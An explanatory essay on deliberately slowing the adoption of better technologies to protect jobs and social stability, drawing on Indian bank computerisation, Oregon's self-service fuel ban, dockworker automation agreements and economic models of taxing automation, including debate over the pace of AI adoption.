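# Deliberately slowing the adoption of better technology to preserve social stability

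## What counts as deliberately slowing a better technology

On 8 September 1983 the managements of 58 Indian banks signed a three-year agreement with three staff unions to limit the use of computers. It restricted the types of machine the banks could install and the work those machines could do, allowed each bank one large computer per town, and kept machines largely out of rural branches. Banks could not dismiss staff because of a new machine, and they had to find a post in the same city or town for any clerk whose work a machine took over. Parliament of India's *Written Answers* (1984) gives the date and the parties, and the Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Computerisation in Banks* (1989) gives the terms.

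Deliberate slowing means that a government, firm or union chooses to adopt a technology known to be better later, or more gradually, than it would based on cost alone. This has happened in industries from petrol stations to dock work. Opinion falls roughly into three camps. Some people would slow adoption until workers and regions can adjust, some would adopt at once and compensate the losers, and some would wait only as long as they are learning something by waiting.

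Few economies in history have let firms choose techniques on the basis of efficiency and profit alone. The economic historian Mokyr (1997) begins *The Political Economy of Technological Change* with the obvious view that a firm adopts a technique if it raises efficiency and profit, and otherwise does not.

### Three tests

A case counts as deliberate slowing if it meets three tests. People at the time knew that the technology was better on cost or quality. Someone with the power to decide chose to slow its adoption. The stated reason was stability, meaning the protection of jobs, regions, public order or people who depended on the old system.

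Slowing a better technology counts as deliberate only if the people responsible knew it was better before they delayed it. In India they did. Three weeks before the signing, the deputy finance minister, Janardhana Poojary, told legislators that computerisation and mechanisation were "the only answer for improving the efficiency" of the banks (Parliament of India, *Bank Frauds*, 1983). According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Mechanisation in Banking Industry* (1984), more than a third of branches had serious delays in balancing their books, and a committee of the banks' own association had concluded that only computers would solve the problem. A case doesn't count if the technology looked doubtful at the time and proved itself later, because the people who hesitated were uncertain, and waiting under uncertainty raises different questions.

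It is harder to establish that a delay was deliberate, because most technologies spread slowly anyway. The Reserve Bank of India's 1989 committee attributed the slow start of branch machines partly to a dispute over what the agreement meant. It also listed cramped city branches, chronic power shortages and a computer industry in which barely half a dozen vendors served banks. So only part of India's delay was deliberate, and how much is unknown.

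The last test looks at the stated reason because motives are rarely on record and public statements usually are. Some statements leave no doubt. In 2019 India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, refused to allow driverless cars, citing the country's four million drivers and the livelihoods of ten million people. Asked about opposing new technology in general, Gadkari answered "not at all", according to Business Standard's *Won't allow driverless cars in India*. Jha (2025), in *Transport Minister Nitin Gadkari Says He Won't Allow Driverless Cars In India*, reported the same refusal six years later. (Whether driverless cars were already better than Indian drivers in 2019 is doubtful, so this case is clear on the reason and weak on the knowledge.)

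Oregon's old rule against drivers pumping their own petrol is less clear-cut. Legislators attached seventeen findings to it in the Oregon Revised Statutes (*ORS 480.315*), with fire safety first and unemployment, "particularly among young people", fourteenth. The list doesn't show how much jobs mattered to the decision. It seems fairest to treat Oregon as a partial case and use it for what it shows about methods.

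### Slowness that does not qualify

Most slowness in the spread of technology is diffusion lag, which comes from ordinary causes such as cost, old equipment or missing skills, with no one holding the technology back. Electricity is the standard example. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on how quickly artificial intelligence is likely to change the economy, draws on the economic historian Paul David's account of American factories. Electric power barely showed in the productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison opened the first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with a motor until they rebuilt their plants around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised people, which they could learn to do only by trying. AT&T's slow automation of its telephone switchboards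 was also diffusion lag. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traced it to the firm's organisation and the size of its local markets.

A safety ban on a harmful product doesn't count either, in this case because the product isn't better. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives the example of a tool from Epic, a medical software company, that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own validation, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, partly because one of the signals it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A hospital that held off buying it was not slowing a better technology. But if a later tool outperformed doctors in careful trials and a hospital still kept it out to protect jobs, that would be deliberate slowing,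 even if the hospital called it something else.

A firm that buys the patent for a longer-lasting product and shelves it to keep selling the old one is deliberately delaying a technology it knows is better, but it does so for profit, so the case does not qualify. It would qualify if the firm held back a machine for five years so that the workers the machine would replace could reach retirement.

### Better for whom

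"Better on cost or quality" doesn't specify whose cost and whose quality. A computer that balances a bank's books overnight is better for the customer and head office, but it may end the career of the clerk who used to balance them.

A better technology can hurt customers as well as workers. Oregon's legislators found that in other states, where self-service is allowed, stations charge a much higher price for full service, and that elderly and disabled drivers who can't fill their own tanks have to pay it. By that account, self-service makes buying petrol more convenient for most people but more expensive for a few. The legislators also denied that self-service lowers prices for long, so they would have disputed that it was better.

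Gains and losses can also fall on different generations. When AT&T replaced its operators with mechanical switches, young women who entered the labour market afterwards found work at about the same rate as before. *Answering the Call of Automation* traced the women who were already operators through census records and found that, a decade later, they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or to have left the labour force.

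A workable definition is that a technology is better if it gives its users as a whole the same service for less money, or a superior service for the same money. A technology can meet this definition without benefiting everyone, and people argue over slowing its adoption because some usually don't benefit.

### The instruments

Those who want to slow a technology have a fairly small set of tools.

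- Outright ban: Oregon prohibited self-service petrol in 1951, a date that Brennan (2023), in *HB 2426 -1 Staff Measure Summary*, gives in a briefing for the state's legislators.
- Quota: a second Indian bank agreement, in 1987, allowed up to 3,500 branch accounting machines by that September and up to 5,700 over the next two years.
- Licence: Oregon required one for non-retail fuel sites, where certain customers could fill their own tanks.
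- Temporary tax: a government could charge a levy on each new industrial robot for ten years and then drop it (a hypothetical example).
- Staged timetable: the Reserve Bank's 1984 committee proposed machines for about 2,500 branches in 1985–87 and for another 6,000 in 1988–89.
- Negotiated agreement: port employers on the US East and Gulf Coasts accepted in January 2025 that they would not fully automate.
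- Duty to keep the old system running: under an amendment to a 2023 Oregon bill allowing self-service, each station would still have to designate someone to serve drivers.

A quota fixes the number of machines and lets the price adjust, whereas a tax raises the price and lets buyers decide how many to buy. A timetable has a built-in end date, but a ban lasts until someone repeals it. Oregon's legislators loosened their ban on self-service fuel in stages. Brennan records that in 2015 they first allowed self-service at night in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. Two years later they dropped the restriction on hours but limited the exemption to small counties in the east of the state.

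Real arrangements combine these tools. The port deal is a negotiated agreement that bans employers from installing equipment "devoid of human interaction", as Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains. Any other new technology needs the consent of both sides, and an arbitrator decides if they can't agree. Fortune (2025), citing a source close to the talks, reported that the ports gained more freedom to modernise in return for hiring workers when they do. The contract runs to 30 September 2030 and, according to the *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) published by USMX, the employers' association, keeps the earlier contract's provisions except where the new one changes them.

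A staged timetable is evidence of deliberate slowing only to the extent that its planners could have gone faster. The Indian committee took the union agreement into account when it drew up its schedule, but it also wanted phases because banks lacked trained staff and infrastructure.

### Displacement and adjustment

Displacement is the loss of a job or trade because a machine or program now does the work. It does not always involve dismissal. The Indian agreement provided for some clerks losing their posts to computers and required the banks to place them elsewhere.

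Incumbent workers are the people already in an occupation when the technology arrives, not those who would have entered it later. The distinction matters because a nineteen-year-old who never becomes a telephone operator can train for something else, while a woman who has worked at the switchboard for fifteen years has built up a skill that employers no longer want.

Adjustment frictions make it harder for incumbents to move to equally good work: the time it takes to retrain, the distance to the nearest suitable job, and the lack of savings to live on in the meantime. Some frictions get worse when many people face them together. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), an economic model of how quickly firms take up AI, points out that retraining requires instructors, course places and counsellors, which governments and firms can't add quickly. If twice as many people lose their jobs in a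 year, colleges don't graduate twice as many, so each person waits longer to retrain.

Attrition is the shrinking of a workforce through retirement and voluntary departure, without dismissals. An employer that loses 4 percent of its staff each year and replaces none of them will be about a third smaller after ten years and half its original size after seventeen. If a machine makes half the posts unnecessary, an employer that spreads the change over seventeen years does not have to dismiss anyone, but one that wants it done in three has to make most of the reduction by other means. Much deliberate slowing amounts to an attempt to bring the pace of adoption closer to the rate of attrition.

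### Adoption pace and development pace

"Slowing down" AI can refer to adoption pace, which is how fast firms and public bodies put existing AI to use, or development pace, which is how fast laboratories build more capable AI. The port contract restrains adoption. A moratorium on training more powerful models would restrain development, but offices could still install existing models.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay divides the process more finely, into four stages that each have their own speed. Invention is the development of new AI methods, innovation is making products from them, adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that commercial deployment often trails capability, by different amounts in different places. Software developers widely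 adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release, while small and medium firms, which employ 60 percent of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and computing equipment to follow.

Levy Yeyati's model shows what it means to change the adoption pace and nothing else. It fixes in advance the share of work that machines will eventually do, call it *s*, and varies only the speed, *k*. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve: slow at first, fastest at the midpoint, slow again near the end. If *a* is the fraction of eventual adoption already reached, then

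displacement per year = *s* × *k* × *a* × (1 − *a*).

The product *a* × (1 − *a*) is largest when *a* is one half, so displacement peaks at *s* × *k* / 4. Doubling the speed doubles the peak but leaves total displacement unchanged, because the displacement also ends sooner. In the slower of two paths that Levy Yeyati compares, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, and displacement peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce per year. The faster path takes 4.4 years, which by the same formula gives a peak of nearly 9 percent.

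People disagree about how separate the pace of AI development and the pace of its adoption will remain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the speed of diffusion as a separate question from when AI matches human abilities across the board. On one view, approvals, liability and the work of reorganising firms will delay adoption however capable the systems become. On the other, sufficiently capable systems will learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own deployment. Faster development would then speed up adoption, and past technologies would be a poor guide.

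Even the current pace of adoption depends on how it is measured. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to about 18 percent, though firms' behavior had not changed to match. On the broader question, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that the share had reached 40.7 percent by that month among firms with at least 250 employees. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from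 the payment company Ramp and puts the share of businesses paying for an AI product above half by September 2026.

None of these figures measures how much of the work AI does. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay notes that in August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. A rule meant to slow adoption could target the number of firms with access or the share of working hours that involve AI, and the share of hours bears more directly on displacement.

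## The case for slowing adoption until workers can adjust

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI "may go too fast for society". He estimated that the United States has two million commercial trucks and said that automating them would save lives and time and cut carbon emissions. But he warned that if two million drivers went at once from earning $150,000 a year to jobs that might pay $25,000, "you'll have civil unrest", and he argued for phasing the automation in.

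Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked Dimon whether he wanted the government to forbid mass layoffs at JPMorgan. According to the World Economic Forum (2026) transcript, he answered "We would agree", on the condition that saving society required it. The answer made headlines, including *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people* (Fore, 2026), but his concession was narrower than that headline suggests. When Minton Beddoes asked whether the government should tell companies not to lay people off, Dimon said no, and that he would prefer local incentives for firms to retrain staff, slow the change and support incomes.

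Dimon did not propose slowing AI itself, saying in the same exchange, "You're not gonna slow it down." Banking Dive quotes him as saying JPMorgan will lose to its rivals if it doesn't work faster, and he expects the bank to employ fewer people in five years. A month later he repeated the trucking argument to investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement* that the bank was deploying AI aggressively and offering displaced workers other jobs.

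Slowing adoption until workers can adjust is a form of gradualism, the view that society should reduce the short-run harm of a change that is good in the long run by phasing it in. Whether sudden layoffs cause unrest is a historical question. They would certainly cost many drivers a large part of their income, and economists have worked out in some detail when such a loss justifies a delay.

### What a delay buys

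Suppose a trade has 100,000 workers, and each year a tenth of those remaining retire or move to other work. Without automation, they would spend a combined 1,000,000 more years in the trade: 100,000 in the first year, 90,000 in the second, 81,000 in the third, and so on. If firms automate every job at once, the workers lose all of those years. Most will find other work, so a lost year here means a year without the old job, not necessarily a year without any job.

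If firms automate 10,000 jobs at the end of each year for ten years, people still do 550,000 job-years of work. Incumbents can do all of it, because the jobs never outnumber the incumbents who remain. They lose 450,000 job-years instead of 1,000,000, and the firms go without 550,000 job-years of automation.

| Pace of automation | Worker-years that incumbents lose | Job-years of automation forgone |
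|---|---|---|
| All jobs at once | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 jobs a year for ten years | 450,000 | 550,000 |
| A tenth of the remaining jobs each year | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| A twentieth of the remaining jobs each year | 0 | 2,000,000 |

In the first three rows, preventing one worker-year of displacement means giving up exactly one job-year of automation. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if a worker loses more from a year of displacement than automating the job for a year saves.

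Slowing adoption below the rate of attrition, as in the last row, makes firms forgo another million job-years without protecting any more incumbents. At the pace in the row above, every incumbent could already stay until they chose to leave. The extra jobs go to newcomers, who can usually train for something else. A limit on layoffs, of the kind Dimon said JPMorgan would accept, would not slow adoption that far, because the bank could still automate a post whenever someone left it.

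Dimon's own figures show how demanding the condition is. A driver who goes from $150,000 to $25,000 loses $125,000 a year. If a driverless system costs $20,000 a year to run, it saves the firm $130,000, so delay loses money overall. If the system costs $40,000, it saves $110,000, and delay pays. The driver's old wage cancels out of this comparison, so the result doesn't depend on the $150,000 figure, which is far more than most American truckers earn. Counting only money, delay pays only if the machine costs more than the displaced worker can earn elsewhere. The lives that driverless trucks might save also count against delay, whatever the machine costs.

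The case for slowing adoption is narrow if gains and losses are counted in plain dollars. Gradualist economists argue that this is the wrong measure, because a dollar a worker loses in the first year after displacement can matter more than a dollar that someone else gains, or that the same worker gains ten years later.

### Why firms may automate too fast

Firms already compare the cost of a machine with the wages it saves, so anyone who wants to slow adoption has to explain why firms would get the timing wrong. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) offers an explanation based on the fact that displaced workers move to new occupations slowly and have trouble borrowing while they do. This explanation doesn't depend on any preference for equality.

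The simplest version of their model has two occupations, and machines can take over the work of one. When firms automate it, wages there fall, and wages in the other occupation rise because firms need more of its output to go with what the machines produce. Workers in the automated occupation want to switch, but openings come at random. Some are unemployed or retrain on the way, and all who switch become permanently less productive because part of their skill doesn't carry over. Their income drops and then partly recovers. They can't borrow against their later earnings to get through the bad years, so they cut their spending.

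Firms use the market interest rate to compare profits now with profits later, and that rate reflects how patient savers are. At 2 percent interest, $100 today is worth about $122 in ten years, so an investor would refuse $100 now if it meant giving up $150 in ten years, but a displaced driver who is behind on the rent and can't get a loan might gladly accept.

For the driver, slower automation roughly means higher wages in the old occupation in the early years but lower income later, because much of the extra output from automation comes only as workers move to jobs where they are more useful. The firm decides as the investor would and has no reason to consider the driver's situation.

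Beraja and Zorzi find an efficiency reason to interfere only when both obstacles are present. If workers could switch jobs at once, any loss of income would be permanent, and they would have no better future to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, they could spread the loss over their lives. When both obstacles are severe, a government should tax automation while workers are moving and stop once they have moved. This holds even if the government weights each group's welfare so that it has no motive to redistribute between them.

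In theory the government could make displaced workers better off without making the others worse off, but it would need a second tool that holds up wages in the other occupation by limiting how many displaced workers enter it. Beraja and Zorzi drop this tool when they turn to the actual economy, because programmes that steer workers between occupations have a mixed record, and without it the policy makes some people worse off.

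They fitted a larger version of the model to the United States from 1980, when about 56 percent of workers had routine jobs. Automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without intervention, and 22 years under the best policy, a tax on investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to between 6.5 and 7 percent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

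Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption. Workers in other occupations lose 0.19 percent, and people who enter the labour market later lose 0.08 percent, because the tax lowers firms' value and therefore their dividends. The weighted total is a gain of 0.20 percent. When Beraja and Zorzi assumed that workers had fewer liquid savings, the total rose to 0.24 percent, and when they assumed that workers responded less to wages when choosing an occupation, it rose to 0.29 percent.

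Beraja and Zorzi call these gains meaningful, but they are small. In the 2022 version of the paper, they estimated the gain at about 4 percent, twenty times the later figure, and recommended automating at half speed or less, advice that Olson (2022) reported. The gain remained positive after the revision, but its size seems to depend heavily on how the model is built, and I expect the next careful version to change it again.

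Governments could compensate displaced workers with money instead of slowing automation, but this would be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that wage supplements would cost about $19,000 per worker, or $1.1 trillion in all, to help displaced workers as much as the tax would. The United States could also get the same effect without a new tax by temporarily cutting its tax subsidies for investment in machines.

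For AI, the argument applies best to workers with little savings. Beraja and Zorzi name autonomous vehicles and automated cashiers as technologies that tend to displace such workers. The argument fits Dimon's truckers better than his bankers, because AI that works with language tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily.

### A tax that fades out

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a similar policy from a different starting point. They assume that firms time their investments correctly and ask what a government should do if it cares more about an extra dollar for someone whose income has collapsed than for someone whose hasn't.

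In one economic model, each job is an island. A machine arrives that can do the work on some islands, and it gets cheaper every year. Workers on those islands can earn no more than the machine costs, including any tax on it, so a 10 percent tax on the machine keeps their wages 10 percent above its untaxed cost. Workers leave those islands at a steady rate. As they go, the tax helps fewer people, while firms use more machines and the tax distorts more of their spending. The best tax therefore starts high and fades to zero.

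For a single disrupted job, the formula is

*τ* = (*W* / *M*) × (*g* − 1) × *e*

where *τ* is the tax rate, *W* is the total pay of the workers still in the job, and *M* is what firms spend on the machines. The value of an extra dollar to those workers, relative to its value to the average person, is *g*. The last term, *e*, is the percentage by which their wage falls when firms use 1 percent more machines. The full formula adds up the same product for every job in the economy, including those whose wages automation raises.

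Suppose the remaining workers earn $10 billion a year, firms spend $5 billion on machines, an extra dollar is worth 20 percent more to the workers than to the average person, and *e* is 0.2. The tax is 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 percent. Some years later, the remaining workers earn $5 billion and firms spend $10 billion on machines. If nothing else has changed, the tax falls to 2 percent.

Lehr and Restrepo applied the full formula to two disruptions, the automation of routine jobs in the United States and the rise in imports from China. They estimated how quickly workers move to other jobs from how long earlier losses lasted. For Americans who held routine jobs in 1985, for example, pay had grown 16 percent less by 2007 than for similar workers in other occupations. Such long-lasting losses imply that few people escape them by changing jobs.

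| | Routine jobs, from 1986 | Chinese imports, from 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected workers who move to an unaffected job each year | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Best tax at the start | 7–16% | 6–15% |
| Best tax later, in the most cautious case | 2.5% by 2010 | 2% by 2005 |
| Welfare of affected workers without the tax | down 1–3% | down 10–12% |
| Gain to affected workers from the tax | 2–4 points | 1–3 points |
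| Cost of the tax to other workers | 1–2 points | 0.01–0.05 points |

The ranges reflect different assumptions about whether households can borrow and whether they share the risk of being among the last to find new work. The most cautious case assumes that they can do both. (The paper's introduction gives narrower ranges for roughly the first decade: 7.5 to 10 percent for routine jobs and 5 to 10 percent for imports.)

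The case for a tax differs between the two columns. With Chinese imports, the affected workers are 1.6 percent of the workforce, their losses are severe, and helping them costs everyone else almost nothing. With routine jobs, the affected workers are about 28 percent of the workforce. At the midpoints of the ranges, averaged across all workers, their gain is 0.84 points and the others' loss is 1.08. The tax is then worth having only if a dollar counts for more when it goes to someone whose income has fallen. Many people would accept that, but it is a judgement about fairness, and Beraja and Zorzi's argument does not depend on one.

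Lehr and Restrepo find that if workers can save, the best policy on routine jobs holds back automation almost completely for about five years. They point out that this amounts to announcing the technology in advance and promising to deploy it gradually from the sixth year. Workers use the time to save and look for other jobs. For truckers, the equivalent would be a published date before which driverless trucks could not replace them.

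The same model does not support slowing the technology itself. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if automation technology had improved at half the speed, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower, even with no tax in place. The equivalent figure for Chinese imports is 0.05 percent. A small tax discourages only the machines that barely pay for themselves, so the economy loses little output and the government collects revenue on the rest. Slower progress makes every machine in use more expensive and raises no revenue. Dimon's approach of phasing in the use of AI while leaving its development alone is consistent with this result.

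These calculations depend more on how fast workers can move than on almost anything else. Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia, which cut its tariffs steeply between 1990 and 1992. They estimate that about 3 percent of workers in the exposed industries left each year, and that such a rapid reform would have made sense only if 20 percent had.

### Taxing robots to reduce inequality

Other economists justify a tax on robots by inequality alone. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) assume that people already in routine work stay there and that only new generations choose other occupations. They find that the tax should last until the affected workers retire and then fall to zero, which is close to the attrition rule in the worked example.

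*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) addresses lasting inequality between people with different skills. An income tax can't distinguish someone whose wage a robot has lowered from someone who has chosen to work less. A tax on robots raises only the first person's wage, so it can be worth having even alongside an income tax. As Lehr and Restrepo note, this reasoning supports a tax in the long run. It is a case for permanently fewer robots, so it doesn't justify a policy meant only to slow the transition.

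Newer models also consider AI and how workers acquire skill. In Szkróbka's (2026) model, the time to start taxing AI is when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual ones. This implies no tax before then, and would give governments a sign to watch for. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models workers who acquire skill through the tasks they perform, and finds that the best policy includes a tax on the profits from automation.

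### If workers wait, or already have support

A tax on automation that props up wages in a declining trade gives workers a reason to stay in it. Lehr and Restrepo tested this by letting workers choose how much effort to put into leaving, and considered cases in which protection reduced that effort by 10, 20 and 50 percent. The tax still starts out positive, because few workers expect to move within the first few years anyway and an early tax hardly affects their plans. But it has to fade faster, because the decision to retrain depends on what the old job will pay in five or ten years. In some cases the tax turns into a subsidy for automation by 2020, which makes staying in the old job less attractive.

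Workers retrain during a delay only if they believe the protection will end. If truckers expect the government to extend every deadline, they have little reason to retrain, and the delay holds back cheaper transport for years without moving anyone into a better job.

Beraja and Zorzi note, however, that workers who can't borrow sometimes change occupation too readily, because a new job is their only insurance. If spells of unemployment are fairly short, a tax that makes these workers less quick to switch does some good, which strengthens the efficiency case for it.

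Income support weakens the case for delay. Neither model would justify slowing automation if a government could send enough money to exactly the people displaced by machines, but officials can't easily identify those people. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, paid out less than one extra cent for each dollar of income workers lost. Dimon called the programme "incredibly poorly done".

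Broader support, such as unemployment and disability pay, reaches displaced workers along with everyone else. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that American taxes and benefits offset about 17 percent of a fall in income, and accounting for this makes the best tax on automation lower and shorter-lived. Beraja and Zorzi's figures already include unemployment benefits worth 40 percent of previous pay. A country whose benefits replace most of a lost wage therefore has less to gain from delay than the United States. But expanding support solely to deal with automation is poorly targeted. When Lehr and Restrepo let the government set both the automation tax and income taxes, it raised income tax rates by only about one percentage point, because most of the extra support would have gone to people whom automation had not affected.

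Some models lead to the opposite conclusion. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2025), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, found that workers do best if the government lowers taxes on capital during the transition, though they gain only 0.7 percent, against 21.6 percent for entrepreneurs. Their model compares workers with entrepreneurs, whereas the gradualist models compare workers in disrupted jobs with workers in safe ones. A policy can help workers on average while hurting those whom machines displace.

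In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025), the economists behind the fading tax, studied how an AI company with a social mission should set its prices. They concluded that a company that values both profit and welfare should charge less than the profit-maximising price, because the efficiency gains outweigh the harm to displaced workers. Only a company that puts labour market stability first should charge more, and then only in the short run. This advice probably differs from the case for a tax because an AI company with market power already charges well above its costs, which slows adoption much as a tax would.

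The calculations may also understate the benefit of delay. Lehr and Restrepo left out the kind of retraining bottleneck that Levy Yeyati describes, although they consider it an important reason for gradualism.

The case for slowing adoption assumes that displaced workers can find other work. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* argues that AI will at first resemble earlier waves of automation, only faster, and will cause deeper disruption later. In the early phase, a trucker can become a warehouse supervisor or an electrician, and a few extra years to make the change would help. If AI later takes over those jobs as well, the trucker's income doesn't recover. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, a permanent loss gives the government no efficiency reason to slow automation, because the worker has no higher future income to borrow against. The government might still want to share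 the gains, but that would require lasting payments or a lasting tax rather than a temporary delay.

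## The case for adopting at once and compensating those who lose

A government that wants to help displaced workers can compensate them without delaying the technology. People who favour this approach accept that better technology ruins some livelihoods. They object to delay because it makes everyone go without the technology so that some people can keep their jobs.

The argument rests on four premises. In the long run, people grow richer because they produce more per hour of work. Delay harms the whole population, while most of its benefits go to organised insiders. Restrictions on a new technology are prone to capture, meaning that a protected group uses them for its own benefit, often after the original reason for them has gone. And the gains from the technology are large enough to compensate the losers and still leave everyone else better off.

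### Growth, insiders and capture

Output per hour doubles in 35 years if it grows by 2 percent a year, and in 70 years if it grows by 1 percent. Much of that growth comes from replacing old methods with better ones, and somebody usually makes a living from the old method.

In *Monopoly Rights*, Prescott and Parente (1999) argue that poor countries are poor because they use inferior technologies and use them badly. In their model, a coalition in each industry has a monopoly on supplying labour or other inputs to every firm that uses a particular production process. Ending these monopolies, which protect old methods, could roughly triple output with no extra inputs. Because the model assumes such a coalition in every industry, this estimate is a poor guide to the cost of holding back one machine for five years, and is more useful as a warning about what happens if every trade wins its own delay.

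Such coalitions survive because the costs of delay are spread thinly. Suppose a machine would cost 10,000 workers $20,000 a year each and save 100 million customers $5 a year each. Blocking it preserves $200 million a year for the workers and costs customers $500 million. Each worker has good reason to join a union, attend a hearing and vote, but hardly any customer will do so for $5. The economic historian Mokyr points out that people who lose to a new technique in the market can still fight it through politics. He has used this to explain why no country has stayed technologically creative for very long, arguing that each round of innovation creates people with a stake in stopping the next one.

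Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy, described several centuries of such fights in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). In one, American dairy farmers wanted protection from margarine, a cheaper rival to butter. Their allies presented the restrictions partly as a defence against fraud, since some sellers passed margarine off as butter. Congress taxed margarine in 1886 and kept a federal tax on it until 1950, when few shoppers could still have needed protection from that fraud.

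Juma thought that people who resisted new technology mostly feared loss rather than novelty, and that opposition grows when the risks come early and the benefits come late or go to a few. If he was right, compensating people for their losses should remove much of the resistance.

When Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots in 2017, the former US treasury secretary Lawrence Summers replied that there was no logic in singling out robots when word processors and airport check-in kiosks also replace labour. He asked why a government would reduce total output instead of dividing a larger output fairly. The objection to singling out robots is probably even stronger for AI, because it is harder to tell which software replaces workers and which helps them. The objection about output is weaker against the small, temporary tax supported by the gradualist models, because that tax reduces output only slightly.

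Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, traces the idea that gains can cover losses to the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who wrote in 1939 that a government could tax those who gain from lower tariffs and compensate those who lose. In the example above, a levy of $2 per customer would raise the whole $200 million and still leave each customer $3 better off. Those who gain can compensate those who lose and still come out ahead whenever total gains exceed total losses plus the cost of running the scheme. But this shows only that a government could pay compensation. The evidence on whether anyone pays it in practice includes two well-documented bargains between employers and unions.

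### The Pacific docks

By the 1950s, West Coast dockworkers had won a great deal of control over their work. A sling could carry no more than 2,100 pounds under ordinary conditions. Some cargo had to be set down on the dock and handled again before it moved on. Eight men commonly worked in a ship's hold, and Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, describes how four drank coffee and played cards while the other four worked.

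According to *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979), leaders of the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union saw trucks and railways taking coastal cargo and feared that the government might step in. In 1957 they informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that dockworkers had in the old rules, instead of defending those rules port by port.

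The Pacific Maritime Association, an employers' association, and the union concluded the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) on 18 October 1960. It gave employers the right to change work methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men", so long as they did not overload individual workers. In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million.

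Keesling reports that about $3 million a year was for early retirement, cash payments on retirement and death benefits. The other $2 million was for a wage guarantee, which applied if machines or new methods cut a man's hours below an agreed level, but not if a decline in trade did. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years' service could collect $7,920 on top of his pension. The employers' liability was capped, so if the fund ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

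*Automation and San Francisco Class “B” Longshoremen* (Lim, 2015) records that members approved the deal by 7,882 votes to 3,695. The Los Angeles branch rejected it. The branch's president thought employers were paying only $5 million for a deal that would save them $50 million a year.

Keesling's figures show what happened next. Tonnage is general cargo plus a fifth of dry bulk cargo, and costs are not adjusted for inflation.

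| | 1960 | 1966 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (million tons) | 19.9 | 31.2 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Hours worked (million) | 23.8 | 26.7 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 4.70 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

During the first contract, productivity rose by 40 percent, but trade grew even faster, so total hours went up. Average hours never fell below the guaranteed 35 a week, so nobody drew on the wage guarantee. By 1966 the fund had a surplus of $13 million, which the union and employers used to pay a bonus of about $1,200 to each man who had been fully registered since 1960 and was still working.

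Carlsson puts the industry's savings in that period at about $200 million, roughly seven times the fund. Keesling's table gives savings of about $160 million for 1961–66, compared with handling the same cargo at 1960 productivity and the later, higher wages. But the labour cost per ton hardly changed between 1960 and 1966, so higher wages absorbed most of the productivity gain. The Los Angeles president was right that the fund was a small share of the savings, but dockworkers were also gaining through higher wages.

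Much of the early improvement came from dropping the old rules rather than from machines. Lim cites the economist Paul Hartman's finding that this accounted for nearly all the productivity gain in work on the dock itself. Some jobs in the hold became harder, including loading coffee. Men who had once loaded 154-pound sacks into rope slings at about waist height now had to stack them to head height on pallet boards. By 1963 the union was demanding that employers mechanise faster to relieve its members, and in 1965 an arbitrator ordered employers to supply more forklifts and winches.

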